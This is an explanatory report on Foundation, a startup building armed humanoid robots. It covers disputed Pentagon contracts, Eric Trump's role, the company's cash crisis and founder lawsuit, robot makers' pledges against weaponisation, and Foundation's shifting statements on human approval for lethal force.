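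It is unclear when developers could first apply. Euromaidan Press reported that the competition had opened, while the ministry's notice said that Brave1 would announce it "soon". Euromaidan Press also called Ukraine the first state to fund combat humanoids. That seems to conflict with the American competition of the previous September, unless prizes and research awards don't count as funding.

The ministry approved 67 new models of ground robot for military use in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press, and none of them walked on two legs.

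### Fedorov's deadline and the argument for wheels

By September Fedorov had left the ministry and was promoting a more ambitious plan. He launched the Army of Robots, a project to bring together engineers, startups and investors, at a technology conference in Lviv on 26 September. "We want to eventually substitute our infantry with these robots," he told Livingstone. He gave the project six months to achieve a confirmed battlefield result with a "humanoid-like" robot, and a year to mount an assault in which robots do the most dangerous work without infantry.

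The first deadline is in late March 2027, and its terms are open to interpretation. The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* describes the aim as a humanoid killing a Russian soldier, but a "battlefield result" could also be a delivery. The term "humanoid-like" is also loose, and the AI-generated film Fedorov showed at the launch included crab-like machines.

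Fedorov's record makes the plan worth taking seriously. He started the Army of Drones in 2022, which opened the Ukrainian market to drone makers and helped form the first strike drone units. He intends to use the same method again: find a problem at the front, fund a team to solve it, test the result with soldiers and produce more of what works. But small drones were already on sale when he began. He told Livingstone that six months leaves no time for research and development, so he will invest first in companies whose weapons have already been tested. No humanoid has a confirmed combat record in Ukraine, and his preference for tested weapons makes it difficult for one to get that record through his funding.

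By early December, more than two months into the six-month period, no public report had described a humanoid in combat there. The ministry's figures for November, the busiest month so far, cover supply and evacuation by ground robots.

Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, argues that wheeled and tracked robots will keep their advantage for now because they are simpler and cheaper than humanoids, have a lower profile and may survive longer. He also regards power, communications and electronic warfare as basic obstacles for any robot that has to stay at the front. He does not rule out rapid progress, and notes a Reuters report that the Chinese military is working towards combat humanoids.

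Parakilas repeats claims about Foundation's Pentagon contracts and its tests in Ukraine, both of which later reporting disputes, but his argument does not depend on them. The prices and payloads strongly support his case on supply runs across open ground. They are weaker evidence about fighting inside buildings, because Ukraine's ground robots mostly don't go there. If Fedorov gets his result by March, it will count against Parakilas only if the humanoid does something a $13,000 tracked robot could not have done.

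## Contracts, investors, production and unpaid wages

Foundation planned to grow in stages. Research contracts would pay for early military work, factories would lease Phantoms for about $100,000 a year, and mass production would eventually make the robot cheap enough to sell in large numbers. The plan is far behind schedule. The company built fewer than 200 robots in 2026, according to a company source, and in the autumn it stopped paying its staff on time.

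### Prices and leases

According to Aishwarya Jain's report for Reuters, Pathak said in July 2026 that industrial customers lease a robot for about $100,000 a year, while the government pays $300,000 for one designed for reconnaissance and handling materials.

The Phantom compares even worse with Ukraine's ground robots at $300,000 than at an assumed price of $100,000. For $300,000, an army could buy 17 cargo robots at $17,000 each. If it lost both kinds of machine at the same rate, the cargo robots would deliver about 38 times as much as the Phantom, compared with 13 times at the lower price.

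In *Humanoid Robots For War And Work*, Koetsier summarises Pathak's case for the $100,000-a-year lease: one robot can work almost non-stop and replace several people. If a factory worker costs $60,000 a year, filling one position over three shifts costs $180,000, so a robot that works as fast as a person would save the factory $80,000 a year. A robot that works at half the speed would do $90,000 worth of work, which is less than the lease costs, even before the factory pays anyone to step in when it gets stuck.

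Leasing also means Foundation has to pay for each robot long before the rent covers its cost. The Next Web gave a unit cost of about $150,000. If that is what Foundation spends to build one, it needs 18 months of rent to recover the money, and 10,000 robots would require $1.5 billion up front. Sacra put the company's total funding at about $21 million after a raise in early 2025, which would build about 140 robots if Foundation spent it on nothing else.

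Foundation has a long-term target of less than $20,000 per robot, the BBC reported. It was far from that target in 2025, when it ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, for a planned run of 100 robots, according to Focal News. That is $22,000 per robot for one supplier's parts, while the target has to cover the whole machine. Larger orders would lower the price, and the bill may include one-off costs such as moulds.

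### Production targets and what Foundation built

| When | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10,000 to 20,000 robots a year by the end of 2026 | NBC Bay Area |
| December 2025 | 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027 | Assembly Magazine |
| Spring 2026 | 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027 | The Next Web |
| June 2026 | At least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027 | BBC |
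| July 2026 | A factory for 5,000 a year to open in October, and work on another for 50,000 a year to start in early 2027 | Jain |
| By December 2026 | 5,000 in 2027, after a move to a larger building | Focal News |

The 40,000 and 50,000 figures for 2027 probably come from the same plan, since the 10,000 robots due in 2026 and the 40,000 due in 2027 total about 50,000.

In its second full year of production, Foundation planned to build about three quarters as many humanoid robots as manufacturers worldwide shipped in 2025. They shipped about 13,000 that year, roughly 90 percent of which came from China, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that eWeek reported.

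The count of fewer than 200 comes from an unnamed company source quoted by NBC Bay Area and cited in *SF Robotics Startup Founders Sue Each Other Over Millions* (Maxwell, 2026). That is less than 2 percent of the 10,000 planned. If Foundation built 40 robots in 2025, its output may have grown almost fivefold, which is respectable for a young hardware company. But at that rate it would build only about 1,000 robots in 2027, a fifth of even the latest target.

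It is unclear whether the October factory ever opened. In December, Focal News still described the larger building as something the founders had planned.

### The $24 million Pentagon contract

Published figures for Foundation's military contracts vary. In October 2025, NewsNation reported that the company was still looking for contracts with the Defense Department. De Boer, in *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots*, put its defence contracts at $10 million. By February 2026 the figure was at least $18 million, according to eWeek, which cited NBC Bay Area's reading of federal contracting data.

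The best-known figure is $24 million, the size of a Pentagon deal that Semafor reported on 3 April. Later that month, Fox Business presenter Maria Bartiromo announced that Foundation had "just secured" the contract, and Pathak and Eric Trump appeared on her programme to promote the robots. The OECD's AI-written incident monitor, which had recorded the Ukraine trial, also recorded this award as fact in *Pentagon Awards $24M Contract for AI-Enabled Humanoid Military Robots* (2026).

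Focal News searched federal spending records for the contract and found no such award to Foundation. It did find four contracts worth $3.22 million held by Boardwalk Robotics, the Florida company that Foundation bought in 2024, and a much larger award to Boardwalk's research partner, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC).

The government's spending database confirms the IHMC award. The record, from USAspending (2025), contains these details:

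| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recipient | IHMC, a non-profit organisation in Pensacola, Florida |
| Military office | Office of Naval Research |
| Project | SquadBot V3, a humanoid for outdoor operations in cities |
| Date signed | 21 August 2025 |
| Maximum value | $24,817,299 |
| Money committed | $1,255,777 |
| Subcontracts reported | None |
| End date | 20 August 2026 |

The $24 million figure probably comes from this contract. The amount fits if someone dropped the digits after the decimal point, and the contract is for a military humanoid. IHMC and Foundation also have a technical link. NewsRadio 92.3's *IHMC Recognized for Excellence in Humanoid Robotics* (2025) describes a new IHMC humanoid called Alex, which the Office of Naval Research helps fund. According to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026), CNBC reported that Foundation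 built the Phantom MK-1 on Boardwalk's robot, also called Alex.

Although the design is shared, the Navy signed the contract with IHMC, not Foundation. The contract record, last changed in December 2025, lists no money passed on to Boardwalk or anyone else. A later subcontract is possible, but it could hardly be worth $24 million when the Navy had committed only $1.26 million to the whole project.

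This explanation doesn't fit The Next Web's description of the $24 million as several research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, because IHMC's is a single contract with the Navy. Foundation may have added up the maximum values of several Boardwalk contracts, which could also explain how NBC Bay Area reached $18 million. eWeek's account gives no contract numbers, so readers can't check that total against the $3.22 million, which comes only from Focal News.

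People close to the company have since told CNBC that the contracts came with the Boardwalk purchase. This is consistent with the October 2025 report that Foundation was still looking for contracts of its own. It also means the Pentagon had chosen Boardwalk, although Fox Business viewers might have thought it had singled out the Phantom. Even so, Wilkins wrote three days after Focal News's report that the company had a $24 million contract "in place".

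Robert Griffin, who told the BBC that six hours of battery life would be very impressive, is a researcher at IHMC, the research partner of a Foundation subsidiary. He is therefore less of an outsider than he first appears, but the connection probably did not lead him to flatter the Phantom, since he was sceptical about what humanoids can do.

Foundation had faced a similar problem in 2024. PYMNTS's *Is Former Synapse CEO Already Moving on With a Robotics Startup?* covered a CNBC report on the company's first fundraising. Foundation's marketing materials had claimed that General Motors would invest and had placed a $300 million order. General Motors denied both claims. LeBlanc confirmed the denial and said he was "embarrassed" that the materials existed, according to The Next Web. He later withdrew the suggestion that Foundation had demonstrated the robot in Ukraine. Investors and military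 buyers would have good reason to ask for documentation of any new contract Foundation announces.

### What a research contract commits the Pentagon to

A contract's maximum value can be far higher than the amount the government has agreed to pay. The government commits money to part of the work and keeps options to order the rest later, which it doesn't have to use. HigherGov (2025), a site that tracks federal contracts, lists IHMC's contract as 5 percent funded, with $23.6 million still uncommitted.

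The contract is for applied research and covers IHMC's costs without any profit. The Navy is paying to find out what a humanoid can do, and it can end up with test results and perhaps a prototype without ordering a fleet. If the tests go badly, it can decline the remaining options.

Boardwalk's own awards came at least partly through the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which has three phases. In Phase 1 a company studies whether an idea is feasible, and in Phase 2 it develops a prototype. In Phase 3 an agency can use money from outside the programme to buy the result or pay for further work.

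Inknowvation's *SupplyBot* lists one such award, which gives an idea of their size. In October 2020, before Foundation existed, the Army gave Boardwalk $111,359 for a Phase 1 project on a humanoid that could resupply soldiers where ordinary ground vehicles cannot go. Boardwalk finished the work a year later. In 2026, Pathak was still presenting much the same job as a future use of the Phantom.

Boardwalk also brought Foundation an Air Force award of about $1.8 million, according to The Next Web. The Next Web also reports that Foundation has a Phase 3 designation, which it describes as making the company an approved military vendor. Under Phase 3, an agency can buy work that follows from an earlier SBIR project without holding a new competition, but it still has to want the robot and find the money for it.

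A production order would instead specify the number of robots, their price, delivery dates and the tests each robot must pass. At Pathak's price, 100 Phantoms would cost $30 million, more than the entire disputed contract.

### Eric Trump's role

Eric Trump has been an investor in Foundation since early 2026 and is its chief strategy adviser, the company told Reuters. He and his brother Donald Trump Jr. have also backed Unusual Machines, Powerus and the drone maker XTEND. Jain notes that the family's stakes in defence firms that compete for government contracts have raised concerns about conflicts of interest.

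After Eric Trump appeared on Fox Business, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called the contracts "corruption in plain sight" and asked whether the Pentagon was "a cash machine for Trump's kids". A Foundation spokesperson told CNBC that Eric Trump had been an investor before he became an adviser, and that he and the company both wanted to bring manufacturing back to the United States.

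That reply doesn't address the conflict of interest. An investor gains if the company wins government work, so having invested first gives Trump more reason to use any influence he has. His own spokesperson offered a stronger defence, telling the Financial Times that he had "no involvement" in Foundation's management, operations, strategic decisions or government contract work. But this is hard to reconcile with his title of chief strategy adviser, or with a television appearance in which he promoted a government contract.

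The dates help Trump more than either statement does. If CNBC's sources are right, the contracts belonged to a company that Foundation bought in late 2024, more than a year before Trump invested. The Navy signed IHMC's contract in August 2025, also before he invested. The finding that other organisations held these contracts discredits Foundation's claim to have won $24 million. It also weakens Warren's charge, because Trump's stake in Foundation could not have influenced contracts awarded before he invested.

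Her concern applies more to contracts Foundation might win next. The company has talked with officials in his father's administration about arming its robots and has proposed robots for the southern border. De Boer describes an earlier pitch to the president's nominee for antisemitism envoy over cocktails at the Waldorf Astoria. None of this proves that anyone acted improperly. But if Foundation won a large order from this administration, the public would need to know who had competed for it and how officials chose the winner.

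### How the money ran out

Most of what is known about the cash crisis comes from CNBC. Economy Media, summarizing CNBC's November report, says that Foundation first ran short of cash in August 2026. The company paid wages about two days late, after one of its backers provided a bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until a larger investment arrives.

Foundation did not receive the larger investment. Since January or earlier, Pathak had been looking for investors who would value the company at $3 billion, and The Next Web reported that he wanted $500 million from them. Some reports treated this proposed valuation as settled, and Wilkins called Foundation a $3.4 billion company. CNBC reported that potential investors worried about how Pathak ran the company, since he was its only board member and owned most of its shares.

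When Pathak's previous company, Synapse, collapsed in 2024, more than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million in deposits. A bankruptcy trustee said that up to $96 million was missing. Pathak blamed Synapse's partner bank, Evolve, which blamed Synapse. CNBC noted that a federal grand jury had looked into possible crimes at Synapse, but prosecutors have not charged Pathak.

Foundation missed its payroll on 30 October and still had not paid two weeks later. It unveiled the Phantom MK-2 on 18 November, during this crisis. Employees then lost their health cover, as IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* (2026) reported on 24 November. According to Faisal, the company later paid a month of back wages but then missed November's payroll for most workers.

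A company spokesperson confirmed delays in three pay periods. Maxwell reported on 8 December that two of the three had since been paid, and the spokesperson said all employees would eventually receive what they were owed.

The crisis drew attention to a $4.6 million loan that Foundation had made to Pathak. Economy Media dates it to 2024, but according to court documents cited by Focal News, he authorised it in August 2025, when he was the only board member. The later date fits the property records better, because a company he controlled bought a $4.6 million house in Sausalito, near San Francisco, in October 2025.

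Pathak told employees that the loan had nothing to do with the cash shortage. He also said he had put his own money into Foundation and took only a nominal salary. But the loan equaled more than a fifth of the $21 million Foundation was known to have raised by early 2025. Foundation had about 80 employees in late 2026. If each cost $12,000 a month, repayment would have covered nearly five months of wages.

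LeBlanc alleges that Foundation also owes about $7 million to suppliers and other creditors. Baro Studio sued the company in August for $1.25 million over unpaid manufacturing costs. Brandon Shrewsbury, the former chief robotics engineer, is seeking $100,000 in severance pay and expenses. Foundation dismissed him without cause in December 2025, six weeks before his first stock options were due to vest. His claim and Baro's both predate the missed October payroll, so Foundation's trouble paying its bills began earlier.

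### LeBlanc's lawsuit and the company's claims against him

Foundation dismissed LeBlanc on 25 November, after he had pressed Pathak to repay the loan and asked the company's lawyer for its supporting documents. In a complaint filed in Los Angeles on 2 December, LeBlanc calls Pathak a "serial fraudster" and alleges wrongful termination, whistleblower retaliation, defamation and unpaid wages.

Foundation's lawyers accuse LeBlanc of using company money and staff to promote himself, his recent book and a competing robotics company he founded. They cite more than $63,000 in charges over 16 days, including about $12,000 in airfare and $12,384 for an Airbnb stay. They also allege that he charged $1.4 million without itemised receipts or a documented business purpose. LeBlanc denies embezzlement and fraud. Missing receipts could mean either poor bookkeeping or misuse of money.

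The two sides disagree on most of the important points:

| Question | LeBlanc's position | The company's position | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did investors know about the loan? | Foundation did not tell them | It did, and the loan was legal | Economy Media says other outlets reported that existing investors knew |
| Why did Foundation dismiss him? | Retaliation for his questions about the loan | "Embezzlement, misappropriation or fraud" | The letter named no specific incident, according to Business Insider |
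| Could Pathak dismiss him? | Only with a unanimous board vote that included LeBlanc | The dismissal was legally justified | CNBC reports that Pathak is the only board member |

Foundation's board records should show whether LeBlanc had a vote, and the papers it gave investors should show whether Foundation disclosed the loan. It is possible that existing investors knew about the loan but Foundation left it out of the material for new ones. LeBlanc says nobody mentioned it when discussing the company's debts in fundraising rounds.

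The court has not decided any of these claims. LeBlanc wants money from the company and Pathak is defending his control of it, so both have reasons to present the facts selectively. The missed wages are better established, because the company's spokesperson confirmed them.

Foundation has also lost people over the dispute. On 30 November it dismissed the four employees in Los Angeles who reported to LeBlanc, and Pathak said their work would move to San Francisco. Arjun Sethi, the third founder, has left too, although his firm, Tribe Capital, remains one of the main investors. Pathak is the only founder still at the company.

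### What this means for weapons tests in 2027

In early December Pathak was seeking another bridge loan, according to Faisal, who cites CNBC. Pathak also hoped that Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate linked to the Trump family, would invest $150 million. That investment could let Foundation pay its debts and keep developing the MK-2. But at $150,000 per robot, the full $150 million would build only 1,000 robots, with nothing left for wages or a factory.

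Foundation could probably run a first weapons test for well under a million dollars, because the test needs only one or two of the robots it already has. The missed wages threaten the test mainly because they could drive away the engineers who know how to make the robot work. Those engineers would have to solve the problems of grip, trigger control and recoil on a new machine.

LeBlanc's departure may also slow the plan. The Next Web credited the former Marine with giving the company its military credibility. Foundation introduced two defence strategy advisers in December, but they cannot immediately replace a founder who had spent two years presenting the robot to the military.

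Deployment in 2027 looks very unlikely. No public record shows an order for armed Phantoms, and US contracting officers normally have to check that a company has enough money to do the work before they award it a contract. Foundation has missed three payrolls and would struggle to pass that check without new investment. If it gets the money early in 2027, it could still fire a weapon from a Phantom by the end of the year, but the US military would then have almost no time to buy and deploy the robot before 2028.

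## Robot makers' promises not to arm their machines

Several older robot makers promised to keep weapons off their robots, but Foundation never did. In October 2025, NewsNation described the startup as "breaking ranks" with those companies and called it the only known company building humanoids specifically for military use.

### Clearpath's pledge in 2014

Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of uncrewed vehicles, appears to have been the first company to promise not to develop killer robots. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy drafted an open letter, dated 13 August 2014, that supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and called for an international ban. The campaign's *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) reprints the letter in full.

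Gariepy defined a killer robot as a system in which "a human does not make the final decision" to take a potentially lethal action. Military use or autonomous movement alone did not make a robot a killer robot. Clearpath kept its military clients, including the American and Canadian defence departments, and offered them robots for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue.

In the letter, Gariepy acknowledged that a computer might make fewer rash decisions under fire than a stressed soldier. But he argued that a robot would not refuse an inhumane order, and that armies with such weapons might come to value human life less.

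Clearpath had 56 employees at the time and called the statement a risk. The following year, The New Atlantis (2015) reported that the company had about 80 employees and still worked for "various militaries worldwide". The pledge evidently did not ruin the company, although Clearpath gave up possible future sales, not an existing product. Clearpath Robotics (2017) announced that Gariepy was the first of 116 company founders from 26 countries to sign a 2017 letter urging the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons.

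### The open letter of October 2022

Clearpath made a broader promise in an October 2022 letter with five other organisations: Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot and the humanoid Atlas; Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit; ANYbotics, which makes four-legged robots; the Chinese company Unitree, which makes both four-legged robots and humanoids; and Open Robotics, which develops ROS, free software that many robots run on. I-Connect007's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) gives the full text of the letter.

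The six robot makers pledged not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that makes them work, and not to help anyone else do so. They also promised to review what customers planned to do with the robots "when possible", and to look for technical features that would make arming them harder. They asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

The companies were more immediately worried about individuals than armies, writing that a few people had recently publicised makeshift attempts to arm commercially available robots. Spot appeared in videos of unauthorised modifications, according to Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots*. The signatories added that they did not object to "existing technologies" that governments use for defence and policing.

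The letter leaves signatories free to do any military work that does not involve arming their robots. It sets no penalty for breaking the promise and appoints no outside body to check compliance. It also leaves unclear whether a company could arm a model sold only to an army, since one of the dangers the signatories described was that these robots are "widely available to the public".

The signatories' call for others not to enable "the attachment of weaponry" is harder to apply to humanoids. Somebody who wants to arm a robot dog has to attach a gun to it, but a humanoid with good enough hands could pick up a rifle. Its maker would have to program it to refuse, and a buyer who can teach the robot new skills from demonstrations might still train it to shoot.

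### What the different promises rule out

A company can refuse all military customers, refuse only to arm its robots, or refuse only to build weapons that choose their own targets. News reports often describe all of these promises as refusals to build "killer robots". Figure, an American humanoid maker, takes the strictest position. Its *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI* says, "We will not place humanoids in military or defense applications", and also rules out any role that requires harming people.

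| Job for the robot | Figure's policy | The 2022 letter | Clearpath's 2014 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a fighter jet | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Scouting a building for soldiers | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shooting when a person approves each attack | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Choosing and shooting targets by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Foundation's plan conflicts with the 2022 letter no matter how much control a person keeps. Whether it also conflicts with Clearpath's 2014 pledge depends on who decides to fire. In October 2025, Pathak told NewsNation that people would make the final decision to use a weapon, an arrangement that Clearpath's definition would have allowed. The reduced human involvement he later described to Duncan could violate the pledge.

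### Where humanoid makers stand in 2026

| Maker | Promise | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | No military work | Developing robots for industry and homes |
| Agility Robotics | No weapons | Supplying Digit for a US Air Force project |
| Boston Dynamics | No weapons | Preparing to build humanoids on a large scale |
| Unitree | No weapons | On a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies |
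| AgiBot and UBTech | Did not join the 2022 letter | First and third in worldwide shipments |
| Tesla | Did not join the 2022 letter | Developing Optimus, initially for car production |
| Apptronik and 1X | Did not join the 2022 letter | Possible competitors to Foundation in military work |
| Foundation | None | Plans to test weapons in 2027 |

The 2022 letter permits work like Agility's Air Force project. South (2026) reports in *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections* that Digit will join drones and ground robots at a repair depot in Georgia. The robots will use cameras and software to look for scratches and damaged rivets on aircraft, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News. Agility's president, Daniel Diez, called defence logistics a natural next step for Digit.

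The Air Force awarded the $1,999,698 contract to Asylon, with Agility as a supplier. Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026) argues that the main purchase is Asylon's software, which is meant to let one person supervise five or more robots. Agility's robot, Digit, will not carry a weapon, so the company is keeping its promise. But the depot services F-15 fighters, so Digit may help keep armed aircraft flying, which Figure's policy would rule out.

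Boston Dynamics may find its promise harder to keep as it grows, because a company that sells tens of thousands of robots can't talk to every buyer as easily as one that sells a few hundred. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company's new chief executive, Rohit Prasad, took over in October as it prepared for mass production.

The letter also never covered some of today's largest manufacturers. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. AgiBot's share was 28.8 percent, or about 4,600 robots.

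Apptronik's and 1X's positions are less clear. Sacra calls them "emerging dual-use competitors" to Foundation, but says only that their robots are for "commercial and specialized applications". This does not show that either company has a military customer or plans to arm a robot.

### How well the promises have held

Buyers can modify and arm a robot even if its maker keeps a promise not to. By December 2022, two months after the letter, a Chinese company had shown a video of a robot dog with a machine gun on its back, designed to be dropped by a drone. Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) links to the video but does not identify who made the dog, so this is not evidence that a signatory's robot was armed.

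Unitree draws the most suspicion. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon added the company to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026. The listing is a judgement about Unitree's ties to the Chinese military, and the article does not describe an armed Unitree robot.

Unitree would have broken its pledge if it had helped soldiers arm one of its robots, or had knowingly supplied a robot for that purpose. A Unitree robot carrying a gun in a Chinese military display would not prove either, because soldiers could have bought it through a dealer and fitted the weapon themselves. Sales records and messages with the buyer would be much better evidence than a photograph.

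Before a sale, Boston Dynamics tries to identify customers who might arm its robots. It asks about their intended uses, explains its terms and stays in contact afterwards, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Boston Dynamics and Others Pledge not to Weaponize Robots in Open Letter* (2022). Open Robotics has far less control because it gives its software away. It admits in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) that its licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep the software out of armed robots. It can only withhold its own staff's help.

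Companies can also change their minds. Skydio, an American drone maker that was not among the six signatories, had led people to believe it would stop the military from arming its drones. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, has since said on a podcast, "This is an area where I've gotten some things wrong." He called it "misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses that seem bad to them. EFF, a digital rights group, takes this to mean that Skydio will not restrict what customers do with its drones, though Bry did not say that Skydio would arm drones itself.

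EFF argues that whether American police arm their drones now depends more on companies' ethics than on any law, and it wants lawmakers to act. The 2022 signatories also asked for legislation, writing that their own commitment was "not enough".

### Whether refusing is pointless

Pathak rejects these promises because, he says, China and Russia do not share them. Assembly Magazine quoted him as saying that pretending robots don't need weapons "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't". He told the BBC that the West has to keep up with China and that an army of humanoids could deter war.

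While he was still at Foundation, LeBlanc made a different argument, one that doesn't depend on what China does. According to The Next Web, he said the company saw "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers".

Some evidence supports Pathak's view of the competition. The Next Web reports that WuBa Intelligent Tech, backed by the Chinese state arms maker NORINCO, secured about $69 million for its four-legged RoboWolf robots. China has also demonstrated a humanoid for military tasks that copies a person's movements. Russia is deploying the Kurier, a robotic mortar that loads and fires without human input. But neither country had used a humanoid in combat when the article appeared.

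Foundation also has American competitors, including Scout AI, which Semafor names among the startups trying to build robot armies with the Pentagon. Scout AI is not bound by Figure's refusal to do military work, although Kalil reports in *Figure AI CEO Launches New $100M Embodied AI Lab* that Scout AI's head, Colby Adcock, is the brother of Figure's chief executive.

Pathak overstated his case when he told Duncan that "no one else shares" the view that companies should not arm robots. Six organisations, including the Chinese company Unitree, had signed a letter expressing that view. His claim is easier to defend if he meant governments, because Unitree's signature does not bind the Chinese army.

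His argument is also stronger against Figure's policy than against the 2022 letter. If every American company adopted Figure's policy, the US military could not buy an American humanoid even to carry supplies. Under the letter, it could still buy unarmed humanoids from the signatories and armed machines from defence companies. Boston Dynamics can therefore refuse to arm Atlas without leaving the United States defenceless, but for the same reason its refusal may do little to reduce the number of armed robots.

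One reply to Pathak is that a norm can be useful even if some countries break it. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigned for a 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, compared them to biological weapons and called for people to stigmatise them in the same way. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union kept a secret programme even after joining the treaty against them, but this did not make the American decision pointless, and most countries did not pursue such weapons.

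The comparison with biological weapons is limited because those weapons are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them, so armies gave up relatively little by renouncing them. An armed robot that worked well would be far more useful. A norm against armed robots would also be harder to police, because a factory humanoid and a military one could be the same machine with different software. The norm against biological weapons has survived cheating, but that doesn't prove this one would.

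The other reply, made by the 2022 signatories, is that armed robots would make people afraid of civilian ones and so threaten the benefits the signatories expected robots to bring. This matters especially for humanoids. Humanoid.guide reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told the BBC that civilians used to friendly humanlike machines might fail to recognise a dangerous one. Foundation makes that confusion more likely by offering the Phantom to both factories and armies.

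EFF notes that Axon, a police technology company, paused work on taser-armed drones for use against school shooters after a national backlash. The humanoid business has shown little sign of similar damage so far. Worldwide humanoid shipments rose 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because of robots in places such as theme parks and shops. That could change quickly if an armed humanoid killed a civilian.

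### The employees who left Foundation

A single unnamed former employee told Focal News that at least two people left Foundation over its turn to weapons. Most of their colleagues evidently stayed, perhaps because they accepted the plan or needed the job.

Sacra's *Foundation's Dual-Use Humanoid Strategy*, which analyzes Pathak's early 2025 interview, shows that people who joined Foundation early had some reason to expect unarmed work. An engineer could have supported the plan he described then and also agreed with everything in the 2022 letter.

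Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation from OpenAI in March 2026 is better documented. Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, left over the company's agreement with the Defense Department and wrote that she was acting on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Her objection did not concern an armed robot.

Robotics engineers who object to weapons have other places to work. NewsNation counted about two dozen companies that were developing humanoids in late 2025, most of them for factories and services.

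## How much the robot would decide for itself

According to Duncan, Pathak envisions giving armed Phantoms increasing autonomy and gradually reducing the human role in decisions to shoot when speed is essential, such as when a robot has less than a minute to act but could save lives.

The company's name alludes to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids robots to harm people or to let them come to harm by failing to act. Pathak emphasises the part about failing to act. By that reasoning, a robot that waits for permission while a gunman fires into a crowd also breaks Asimov's law.

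The proposal does not specify who would judge how much time is left. If the robot's software does, the same software would pick the target and determine whether it needs permission to shoot. A minute is a long time in a gunfight, so most shooting inside a building would qualify for the exception. The exception could therefore cover much of the work Foundation wants to arm the robot for.

### What the company has promised

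Foundation's position was stricter at first. In November 2025, Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* reported the company's explanation that its robots would not be autonomous and that human operators would decide whether to fire. The following March, Foundation told Time magazine, in an article reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), that it intended to follow the Pentagon's rules, which Time described as requiring a "human green light" for each engagement.

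| Date | Foundation's position | Source | Could the robot fire without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI flags targets and people make the final decision | NewsNation | No |
| November 2025 | Operators determine whether to fire | Electronics360 | No |
| March 2026 | The robot needs a human green light, as under Pentagon rules | The Independent (Uganda) | No |
| June 2026 | A person approves lethal force, with exceptions to avoid a catastrophe | Hiru News | Sometimes |
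| By August 2026 | Human involvement tapers when speed is essential | Duncan | Yes, in urgent cases |
| November 2026 | A person keeps the final decision on force | InternetUA | No |

The statements from March and November conflict with what Pathak said in the summer. If a robot fires in the last 30 seconds because nobody has answered, it has not received a green light, and no person has made the final decision to fire.

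Foundation could reconcile them by defining "final decision" more loosely. Michael Horowitz, a defence official in the Biden administration, told Duncan that the US military would use more advanced autonomous weapons once commanders had approved an attack and lawyers had cleared it. He said that under Pentagon policy the last point at which a person is responsible may move, but "human responsibility never goes away". If the final decision is a commander's order to send an armed Phantom into a house, Foundation can keep its November promise while the robot chooses whom to shoot inside, which most people who read the promise would not expect.

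A promise to follow Pentagon rules also changes whenever the rules do. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January Pentagon memo apparently dropped a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". LeBlanc has since left the company, and Pathak, who proposed the exceptions, still runs it.

The Next Web sees a further tension between keeping people in charge of lethal decisions and Foundation's aim to "reduce teleoperation needs over time". The two are compatible in principle, because a robot can walk through a house by itself and still wait for permission to shoot. But an operator who gets a sudden request to fire while supervising ten robots has only a few seconds of video to go on, whereas one who has steered the robot from room to room knows who is in the house.

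### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a Phantom with a rifle enters a house ahead of six soldiers, and somebody steps into the corridor holding a long object.

In the detection step, the robot's cameras pick up a moving shape and software marks it as a person. The BBC reports that the cameras give the robot a 360-degree view. This step is the easiest to automate, though smoke or darkness can make it fail.

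*Identifying* a target means determining whether an object is a rifle or a crutch and, if it is a rifle, whether the person carrying it is an enemy fighter, a friendly soldier or a frightened householder. Time asks whether an AI would recognise, as a human would at once, that a child with open scissors who runs towards a soldier poses little danger.

Deciding whether to shoot is a separate step from identifying an enemy. The person may be surrendering, or a family may be behind a thin wall. The robot might also be able to retreat.

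In the firing step, the robot aims and pulls the trigger. The scene can change between the decision and the shot, so a person or an automated system has to be able to cancel the shot.

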